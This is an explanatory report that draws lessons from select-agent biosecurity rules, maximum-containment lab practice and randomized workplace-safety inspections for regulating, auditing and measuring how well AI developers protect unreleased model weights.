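The university's summary, CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show That the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism*, describes a two- to fivefold increase in the cost of select agent research. The Scientist's headline, *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, blamed the laws. But papers on *Klebsiella*, which was not regulated, also became more expensive. If the same factors raised the cost of anthrax and Ebola papers by the same proportion, the increase left to explain is about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola.

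The laws may not explain all of that. The anthrax letters prompted both the new rules and a large increase in funding, so comparing the years before and after can't easily separate their effects. *Klebsiella* is a poor comparison unless its funding grew in the same way. New money often goes first to buildings, equipment and inexperienced teams, and papers follow years later. Morse adds that the study did not account for whether scientists had moved to costlier kinds of research, such as experiments on monkeys in high containment. Universities had also begun to charge more of their researchers' salaries to grants. The researchers acknowledged that their data were soft.

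The number of papers published in the field each year rose markedly, more institutions took part, and military laboratories collaborated more. New scientists entered the field, though many did not stay, perhaps because they were students who left after their degrees. International collaboration declined for anthrax but not for Ebola. In interviews, nearly all scientists complained about paperwork, and most said that collaboration had increased since 2002 but that exchanging organisms, especially with foreign partners, had become slower and more tedious.

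The study suggests that total output is a poor measure of how security affects an AI lab's work. A lab that triples its budget while tightening its controls may publish or build more than before, and its managers may not notice that each result costs more. They could compare restricted projects with similar unrestricted ones, as the Carnegie Mellon team tried to do, but should record the size and type of each project so that they don't attribute the added expense of a harder problem to security.

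#### Critics of the select agent rules

The microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and David Relman argued that the rules could leave society more vulnerable by hindering work on vaccines and treatments for the listed diseases. They also suggested that some curators had destroyed collections of microbes rather than register them. Morse points out that nobody knows how many collections were lost, or how many would have closed anyway for lack of money.

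Surveys support the complaint that the rules were burdensome more than the claim that they did serious damage. In 2004 and 2005, over 20% of select agent researchers said the rules affected their ability to collaborate, and about 40% said they had spent research money on required security upgrades. In a later survey, 93% agreed that the government should regulate these organisms. But many feared that an accidental violation would damage their careers, as CDC staff did after the anthrax incident.

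There is also no good evidence of how much theft the rules prevent. Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories filed 727 reports of lost or released select agents but no reports of theft. That is reassuring, but theft was probably rare before the rules too, and laboratories may not notice when a small sample is stolen.

### What slows work in maximum containment

*The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* (Shurtleff, Garza and colleagues, 2012) describes a working day in a BSL-4 laboratory in enough detail to separate the delays caused by security from those caused by safety. The researchers worked at the Army's infectious-disease institute and similar laboratories. The paper describes laboratory practice but does not measure how much research it prevents.

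Most of the time spent on security comes before the work starts. Medical and behavioral checks usually last one or two months. A background investigation takes from three to 24 months, depending on the clearance and the person's history. In the worst case, a scientist hired for a two-year project could receive permission to start only as the project ends. After that, security mainly consists of badges, codes and an inventory that inspectors check against the contents of the freezers.

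Safety procedures slow the work. Entering takes at least 15 minutes and leaving about 20, so a scientist who goes in twice a day spends about 70 minutes on the doors, showers and suit. Changing the suit's gloves can take up to 30 minutes more. Work inside is also slower, because she has to switch air hoses as she moves around and handle tiny tubes through at least two pairs of gloves.

Scientists have responded by doing as little work as possible in the suit. They label their tubes outside, grow uninfected cells in an ordinary laboratory, and chemically kill samples so they can analyze the genetic material elsewhere. The face shield gets in the way of a microscope's eyepieces, so they attach a camera and look at a screen. Before anyone may remove samples killed by a new method, the laboratory has to prove that the method works, which can take a month. After that, staff can use it without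 testing every sample.

An AI lab could plan work on isolated systems in the same way. Researchers would write and debug their code outside those systems on a small, harmless model, then bring the finished code in to run on the protected weights. Security staff would thoroughly review and approve certain kinds of output once, such as tables of test scores, so that nobody had to review each table. Managers would start background checks months before a project needs people, because they can't speed up the checks if a model is late.

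### NIH's attempt to extend the rules and lighten them

Before the government created Tier 1, it applied the same controls to every select agent, including those that would make poor weapons. In 2009 its advisory board recommended shortening the list or dividing it by risk. Besides checks on staff, the Tier 1 rules require three physical barriers, an intrusion alarm, a known response time for guards and a yearly briefing on insider threats.

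NIH now proposes a similar division for biosafety. Its August 2026 draft would extend the rules from genetically modified material to natural pathogens, toxins and prions. To avoid overwhelming local committees with paperwork, NIH would sort research by risk. The riskiest would need federal oversight, some would need approval from the institution, and the investigator would be responsible for the rest. A project that another federal agency already regulates could proceed under that agency's oversight.

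NIH held six regional listening sessions before writing the draft and accepted comments until October 19. The final policy would take effect six months after publication and would cover both existing and new grants.

Whether the draft reduces the burden depends on how much research NIH leaves to investigators. It covers nearly any genetically modified cell, other than a plant cell, that might pose a risk to human health, which includes a great deal of ordinary biology. Committees that are unsure where a project belongs will probably choose the stricter category. NIH could counter this by publishing many examples of work that needs no committee review.

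### Security duties of AI developers

Governments have asked less of AI companies than of universities with defense contracts, and have left them more freedom to decide how to comply.

| Source of the duty | What a developer must do about security | Closest university experience |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework that explains how it secures unreleased weights | False reports at Georgia Tech and Penn State |
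| EU AI Act and code of practice | Protect the model adequately; under the code, name the attackers it plans for and meet a list of security objectives | Universities' requests for flexibility under CMMC |
| US defense contracts | Protect the government's information on its systems | Enclaves |

#### California

SB 53 requires developers to publish a framework if they have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earn over $500 million a year. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights against theft or tampering by outsiders and insiders. The law sets no minimum level of protection, but it prohibits the company from making materially false statements about following its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

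The university settlements show why such a ban can be effective. Security staff know when a public claim is wrong, and it is much easier for a government lawyer to prove that a promised control was missing than that security was inadequate. But an AI company writes its own framework and can lower its legal risk by promising less, whereas Penn State could not rewrite the 110 requirements. Anthropic treats most of its security roadmap as goals rather than hard commitments, which fits this incentive but may have other reasons. It therefore helps to check whether a framework says anything specific enough to be false.

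#### The European Union

The AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the most capable general-purpose models and the facilities that house them. The voluntary code of practice explains what that could mean. Companies that sign it must say which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders as well as outsiders who don't work for a state. The code lists measures such as keeping a register of every place the model weights are stored and running background checks on people who can access them. Companies may substitute other measures that achieve the same objective.

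Universities asked the Pentagon for similar flexibility. It suits AI labs, whose systems change too fast for a fixed list. But a regulator can check a list of 110 requirements with fairly ordinary staff, while judging whether a substitute is equally good takes experts whom AI companies also want to hire. The universities' second request, for access to the government's own specialists, would therefore help both sides.

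#### The US government

No federal statute appears to set a general security standard for model weights. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued an export rule that would have required licenses to send the most advanced unpublished weights to many countries. In May, just before companies had to comply, it announced that it would withdraw the rule. Universities had the same experience when the Pentagon suspended outside certification four months before it was due. An organization that was building its defenses only to pass certification would have had little reason to finish them.

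AI companies that handle controlled unclassified information for the Defense Department are subject to the same cybersecurity rules as universities. These rules protect the government's files but not the contractor's inventions. A company could keep the military's documents in a well-run enclave, receive a perfect score of 110, and store the weights of its best model on a server outside the enclave. The score would be accurate for the enclave, but a customer would be wrong to apply it to the whole company.

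The hypothetical 400-person lab may earn too little for SB 53's framework requirement to apply, but it will probably want government customers and European users. It could keep one list of every security promise it has made, whether in a contract, a framework or a form. The list would show which systems each promise covers, who confirmed it and when it was last tested. The engineer who runs the relevant control would sign before the executive does, and could refuse without penalty. Georgia Tech's score of 98 would have been hard to enter on such a list, because nobody could have named the system it covered.

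## Checking from outside whether security has improved

Officials who read Georgia Tech's score of 98 could not tell that it described no actual system. People outside an AI lab have much the same difficulty telling whether its security has improved. When Anthropic postponed training its next model in November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", Johnson reports. If training starts in January, outsiders will learn only that Anthropic was satisfied with its own progress.

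A lab can announce a new policy or double its security staff while engineers keep copying model weights to the same unapproved server. To find out whether anything has changed, an outsider has to see what happens when someone tries to copy the weights. They also have to work out what would have happened without the new policy, a problem workplace accident researchers have faced for decades.

### Random inspections in California

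From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, inspected randomly chosen workplaces in dangerous industries. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 that were eligible but apparently not chosen. It matched each inspected workplace with one in the same industry and region, using the closest in number of employees if there were several.

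Compared with the matched firms, the inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries a year after the visit, and 26% lower injury costs. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied. They found no sign that inspections caused job losses or closed firms, though their estimate for sales was so imprecise that an 8% fall would also fit the data.

In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) explained why simpler before-and-after comparisons mislead. Inspectors often visit a workplace because someone has just been hurt there. Injuries tend to decline after an unusually bad year anyway, so the inspection may not have caused the decline. Similarly, an AI lab that hires a new security chief after a break-in will probably go a year without another break-in, even if the new chief does nothing.

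Reported injuries can also rise when a workplace is no more dangerous, because inspectors often tell firms to keep better injury logs. In the late 1980s, the injury rates reported by very large factories more than doubled after the federal safety agency fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor record-keeping. The California study avoided this problem by counting workers' compensation claims, which nobody has a new reason to file after an inspection. An AI lab could similarly be tested by having an outside team try to break in, since the results don't depend on how carefully the lab logs its own incidents.

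Levine also warned Congress about voluntary programs. One federal safety program admits only firms with injury rates below the industry average, so its members look safe even if the program achieves nothing. A voluntary security certificate for AI labs would have the same flaw if only labs that expected to pass applied.

Levine described his study as a randomized controlled trial, but the Department of Labor disagreed when it reviewed the evidence. Cal/OSHA chose the inspected firms at random, but the researchers did not have its list of candidates and had to pick the comparison firms themselves. Inspectors may have chosen some of those firms and then skipped them. The department rated the evidence "moderate". It was reassured that injuries in both groups had followed similar trends before the inspections, which a simple before-and-after comparison cannot show.

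The same researchers later studied a federal program that did have a list. Its inspection lottery included 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, reports that workplaces selected by the lottery had 3% fewer serious injuries over about four years. If inspections had no effect, chance would still produce a difference this large about 7% of the time. The 3% difference understates the effect of a visit, because inspectors never reached about a fifth of the selected workplaces and did visit about a quarter of the others.

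Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimate that each workplace inspection prevented 9% of serious injuries over five years, which suggests that inspections help modestly. They also estimate that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit would help most. An assessor of AI labs can use random checks to measure security and targeted checks to improve it.

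### Why counting thefts won't work

Injuries are common enough to count. Thefts of model weights are rare, and the thief tries to hide them.

Suppose 20 labs hold valuable models and inspectors visit ten of them. Each uninspected lab has a 5% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, and inspections cut that to 2.5%. Even with this large reduction, there is a 46% chance that a year will pass without a theft in either group. After ten years, we would expect about five thefts at the uninspected labs and two or three at the others, a difference that could easily be luck. The count would also omit thefts that nobody noticed, and the inspected labs would probably notice more of theirs.

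Thieves can also adapt to an inspection, which factory hazards cannot do. Putting guards on nine of ten dangerous machines makes a firm's workers safer, but if a lab closes nine of ten routes to its weights, a determined thief will look for the tenth. An AI lab therefore cannot infer much from the 9.4% figure from California about how many thefts inspections would prevent. The method is still worth borrowing, which means choosing at random what to inspect, comparing it with something similar that was not inspected, and using records that the inspection does not distort.

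### How the government inspects select agent laboratories

Biology labs have been inspected, partly to prevent theft, for more than twenty years. At the end of 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program, run jointly by CDC and the Department of Agriculture, had 230 registered organizations, 36% of them academic. Inspectors made 196 visits that year, though some organizations may have had more than one. New applicants have to pass an inspection before they may hold any listed organism, and registrations typically need renewal at least every three years.

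According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Inspection Checklist for Inspections*, a laboratory must, without advance notice, let inspectors into any site where regulated work takes place and let them copy any related records. But the program has a computer system that handles scheduling and gives laboratories a preview of what inspectors will assess. On an announced visit, inspectors see the laboratory after its staff have prepared for them. Such a visit is still useful for checking locks and alarms, which are hard to improvise, but less useful for finding out whether people usually hold the door open for one another.

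If inspectors find serious problems, the program can put a laboratory on a corrective plan, suspend or revoke its registration, refer it for possible fines, or notify the FBI. The program publishes the totals in its annual report, but they are easy to misinterpret.

| What the program counted in 2024 | Number | What the number leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 196 | How well the laboratories did |
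| Registrations suspended or revoked | 0 | Whether laboratories were careful or inspectors lenient |
| Matters passed to the FBI for possible investigation | 14 | What the FBI concluded |
| Reported releases, including exposures of workers | 273 | Whether accidents were frequent or staff were good at reporting them |
| Reported losses | 9 | Whether each was a clerical error or an unrecognized theft |
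| Reported thefts | 0 | Whether anyone stole material without being noticed |

The program concludes that most of its laboratories comply because it identified few compliance problems. That conclusion depends on inspectors having looked hard, and outsiders cannot tell from the totals how hard they looked. Even so, government staff who can open freezers and copy records are a much better source than a laboratory's self-assessment. Inspections also don't guarantee that problems get fixed, as Basbug and colleagues found in university records.

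A second public document reports on the inspectors' performance rather than the laboratories'. In 2025 the Federal Select Agent Program issued 164 final inspection reports, 88% of them within its target of 30 business days. Every report had been on time in the previous three years, and nearly all the late ones in 2025 followed a 43-day lapse in government funding that autumn. Prompt reports help laboratories fix problems sooner, but a program could issue every report on time and still miss every serious violation. Inspectors also twice found a problem urgent enough to demand immediate action, and that figure is more informative. An AI regulator could publish the same figure each year, along with how long the companies took to fix each problem.

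No government agency inspects AI labs' protection of model weights in this way, so outsiders have had to rely on leaks, published statements and what the companies admit.

### What outsiders know about OpenAI and Anthropic

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who placed the companies at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the same rating. Reuters said it could not independently verify the story.

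Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed on the record that neither company is "fully at Rand SL-3". She explains in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) that better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and restricting what employees can access, all of which could slow model development. She wants the government to share classified threat assessments with the companies. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the labs could do much more and "should frankly be required to".

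Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. The objection is reasonable, because outside reviewers may miss a protection that the company doesn't disclose. But they may also miss a forgotten server, so the true level of security could be higher or lower than RAND estimated. Anthropic could settle the matter by giving RAND that access.

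Anthropic's own statements support part of the criticism. According to Faisal, the company said in an August risk report that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. It described two kinds of attacker as "out of scope" for its current safeguards: sophisticated insiders, and states that combine several zero-days (flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about). It added that no leading developer could stop these attackers, and that it was investing heavily in becoming able to stop them.

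A company has little reason to exaggerate its own weaknesses, so this admission is stronger evidence than the anonymous rating. It shows that Anthropic falls short of SL4 and SL5, which are meant to stop states. Whether Anthropic meets SL3 remains unclear, because "sophisticated" insiders may be more capable than those RAND had in mind for that level. The statement that nobody else does better is weaker evidence, since Anthropic cannot inspect its competitors' security.

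None of this shows whether either company has improved. No earlier rating by the same reviewers appears to be public, and a single rating can miss a lot of progress, since a lab might fix its data centers, software and hiring and stay at the same level because of one remaining weakness. A lab can also fall behind without changing anything. On December 2, the National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies threaten the encryption that protects sensitive data. The warning gives foreign governments that read it a new reason to break in, so controls that were adequate in November may not be now.

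### What a score for public promises can show

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to protect unreleased model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Three of the questions were about weights: whether the company had cybersecurity practices for them, a program to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff could access them.

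The companies averaged 53% overall but only 17% on weight security, where 11 of them, including Meta, Apple and Nvidia, scored zero. If the three questions count equally, 17% is eight points out of 48, so the other five companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) earned about half of the points available to them.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that they found poor security. The companies had not promised to publish how they protect weights, and some may keep quiet because the details would help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the commitment is a poor fit for some signatories because they largely don't develop models. The researchers deliberately ignored leaks and news reports, so each company controlled its own score. A company could move from zero to 100% without changing its security, by publishing three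 documents that honestly describe protections it has had for years or misleadingly suggest protections it lacks.

The score therefore measures disclosure, and a higher score next year would not necessarily mean better security. Disclosure is still worth measuring because once a company has published a specific claim, such as that two people must approve any access to the weights, an auditor knows what to test. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after signing a commitment, with evidence that outsiders can verify. The White House commitments included no way to monitor whether companies kept them.

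### What auditors would see

Financial auditors read companies' confidential records and publish a conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for companies whose AI systems are no more than a year behind the best. Auditors would check each company's claims about safety and security, then compare its practices with its own policies, the law and the best practice in the industry. The audits would cover four kinds of risk, including theft of models and user data.

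The auditors would look at the whole company as well as its models, because a model can cause harm before the public uses it. Depending on the audit, they could examine the inside of a model, how the company trained it and how the company used its computing power. They could also read records of decisions and interview staff. The outside investigators of the attack on Hugging Face had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards. Under this proposal, auditors could change the scope of an audit when they find something unexpected.

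Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit deserves, so a company could get a very reliable audit that finds very poor security. RAND's levels instead describe how capable an attacker the security is meant to stop.

| Level | What supports the auditor's conclusion | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company, mostly about particular systems | The best of current practice; recommended for all frontier AI |
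| AAL-2 | More confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements, a view of the whole company | Recommended soon for the most advanced companies |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted, across all relevant systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The lower assurance levels leave an important gap in checking security. Someone who relies on an AAL-1 audit still has to trust the company about much of what the auditor did not see, as the Pentagon trusted Georgia Tech.

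#### Keeping the lab's secrets

An auditor who learns how a lab protects its weights, and where that protection is weak, becomes a target for the same spies who target the lab. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could read material too sensitive even for that and give the auditors a summary or an analysis. This would keep the documents inside the building, but the auditors would need to know that nobody at the company had tampered with the AI system or with what it was given to read.

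The board, executives and in some cases regulators would read the full report, while the public would get a summary or a redacted version. The company could correct factual errors but should not influence the conclusions. As with incident reports, the outsider rather than the company should decide what to cut from the public version.

#### Keeping auditors honest

A company that pays its auditor can hire a more agreeable one next year. The proposal would require auditors to disclose financial ties, standardize their contracts so that companies can't shop around, and impose a waiting period before people move between auditing and industry. It also calls for a nonprofit that audits the auditors and can revoke their accreditation, modeled on the body that oversees financial auditors in the United States. Several contributors work at organizations that already evaluate AI companies, such as METR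 and Apollo Research, so they are well informed about the plan but might also gain work from it.

Audit findings also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change. Under their proposal, auditors would review aspects that change slowly, such as safety culture, at intervals, return after a serious incident or a major release, and monitor software settings continuously. For example, if an audit in March finds that 12 people can read the weights and the organization adds a data center in June, that finding should expire until someone counts again.

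### How many systems to check

Even auditors with full access can't examine everything, so an audit that finds no violations doesn't show that a lab has none. Suppose one in ten of a lab's systems breaks the security rules, and an auditor checks 20 at random. The chance that all 20 comply is 0.9^20, or about 12%.

| Share of systems that break the rules | Chance that 20 checks find none | 50 checks | 100 checks |
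|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 12% | 0.5% | Under 0.01% |
| 1 in 20 | 36% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 82% | 61% | 37% |

The table assumes a large number of systems. In a small lab with 50 systems, five of which break the rules, an auditor who checks 20 would miss all five only about 7% of the time, because those 20 are 40% of the total.

Sampling is a good way to estimate how common a bad habit is, but it will probably miss a single exposed copy of the weights. If one of 1,000 servers holds that copy, checking 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding it. The auditor should therefore examine every system that can reach the weights and sample the rest.

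The arithmetic also depends on the auditor recognizing a violation when she sees one. If she notices only half of them, a lab where one system in ten breaks the rules will look like a lab where one in twenty does, and her chance of finding nothing in 20 checks rises from 12% to 36%. She also has to draw the sample herself, because staff may try to influence what she sees. Eastern University's staff tried to keep their worst performers away from the real auditors. The list she draws from has to be complete, because a server missing from it can't be selected.

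Small samples are even worse at showing improvement. Suppose an auditor finds four violations in 20 checks in January and two in 20 checks in July. Even if nothing had changed, chance would put at least four of those six violations in January about a third of the time. The drop is therefore weak evidence that the lab has halved its violations, though the lab will want to announce that it has. The auditor needs larger samples, or other evidence that points the same way.

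### Evidence to ask for

An assessor who visits the hypothetical 400-person lab, and wants to know if it is more secure than a year ago, should ask for:

- a list of every place that holds the weights, to compare with cloud bills and network records
- the logs of who opened the weights on dates that the assessor picks, including a holiday weekend
- the results of two attempts by an outside team to copy a dummy model, a year apart and under the same rules, with the time the lab took to notice each one
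- the serious findings from the last assessment, and a chance to test the repairs
- the number and age of open exceptions to security controls, now and a year ago
- the year's known lapses, divided into those that staff reported, those that the security team found and those that outsiders found
- the record of a case in which security staff stopped a senior researcher or delayed a release, including who tried to overrule them
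- private interviews with people the assessor chooses, among them contractors and the security engineers themselves
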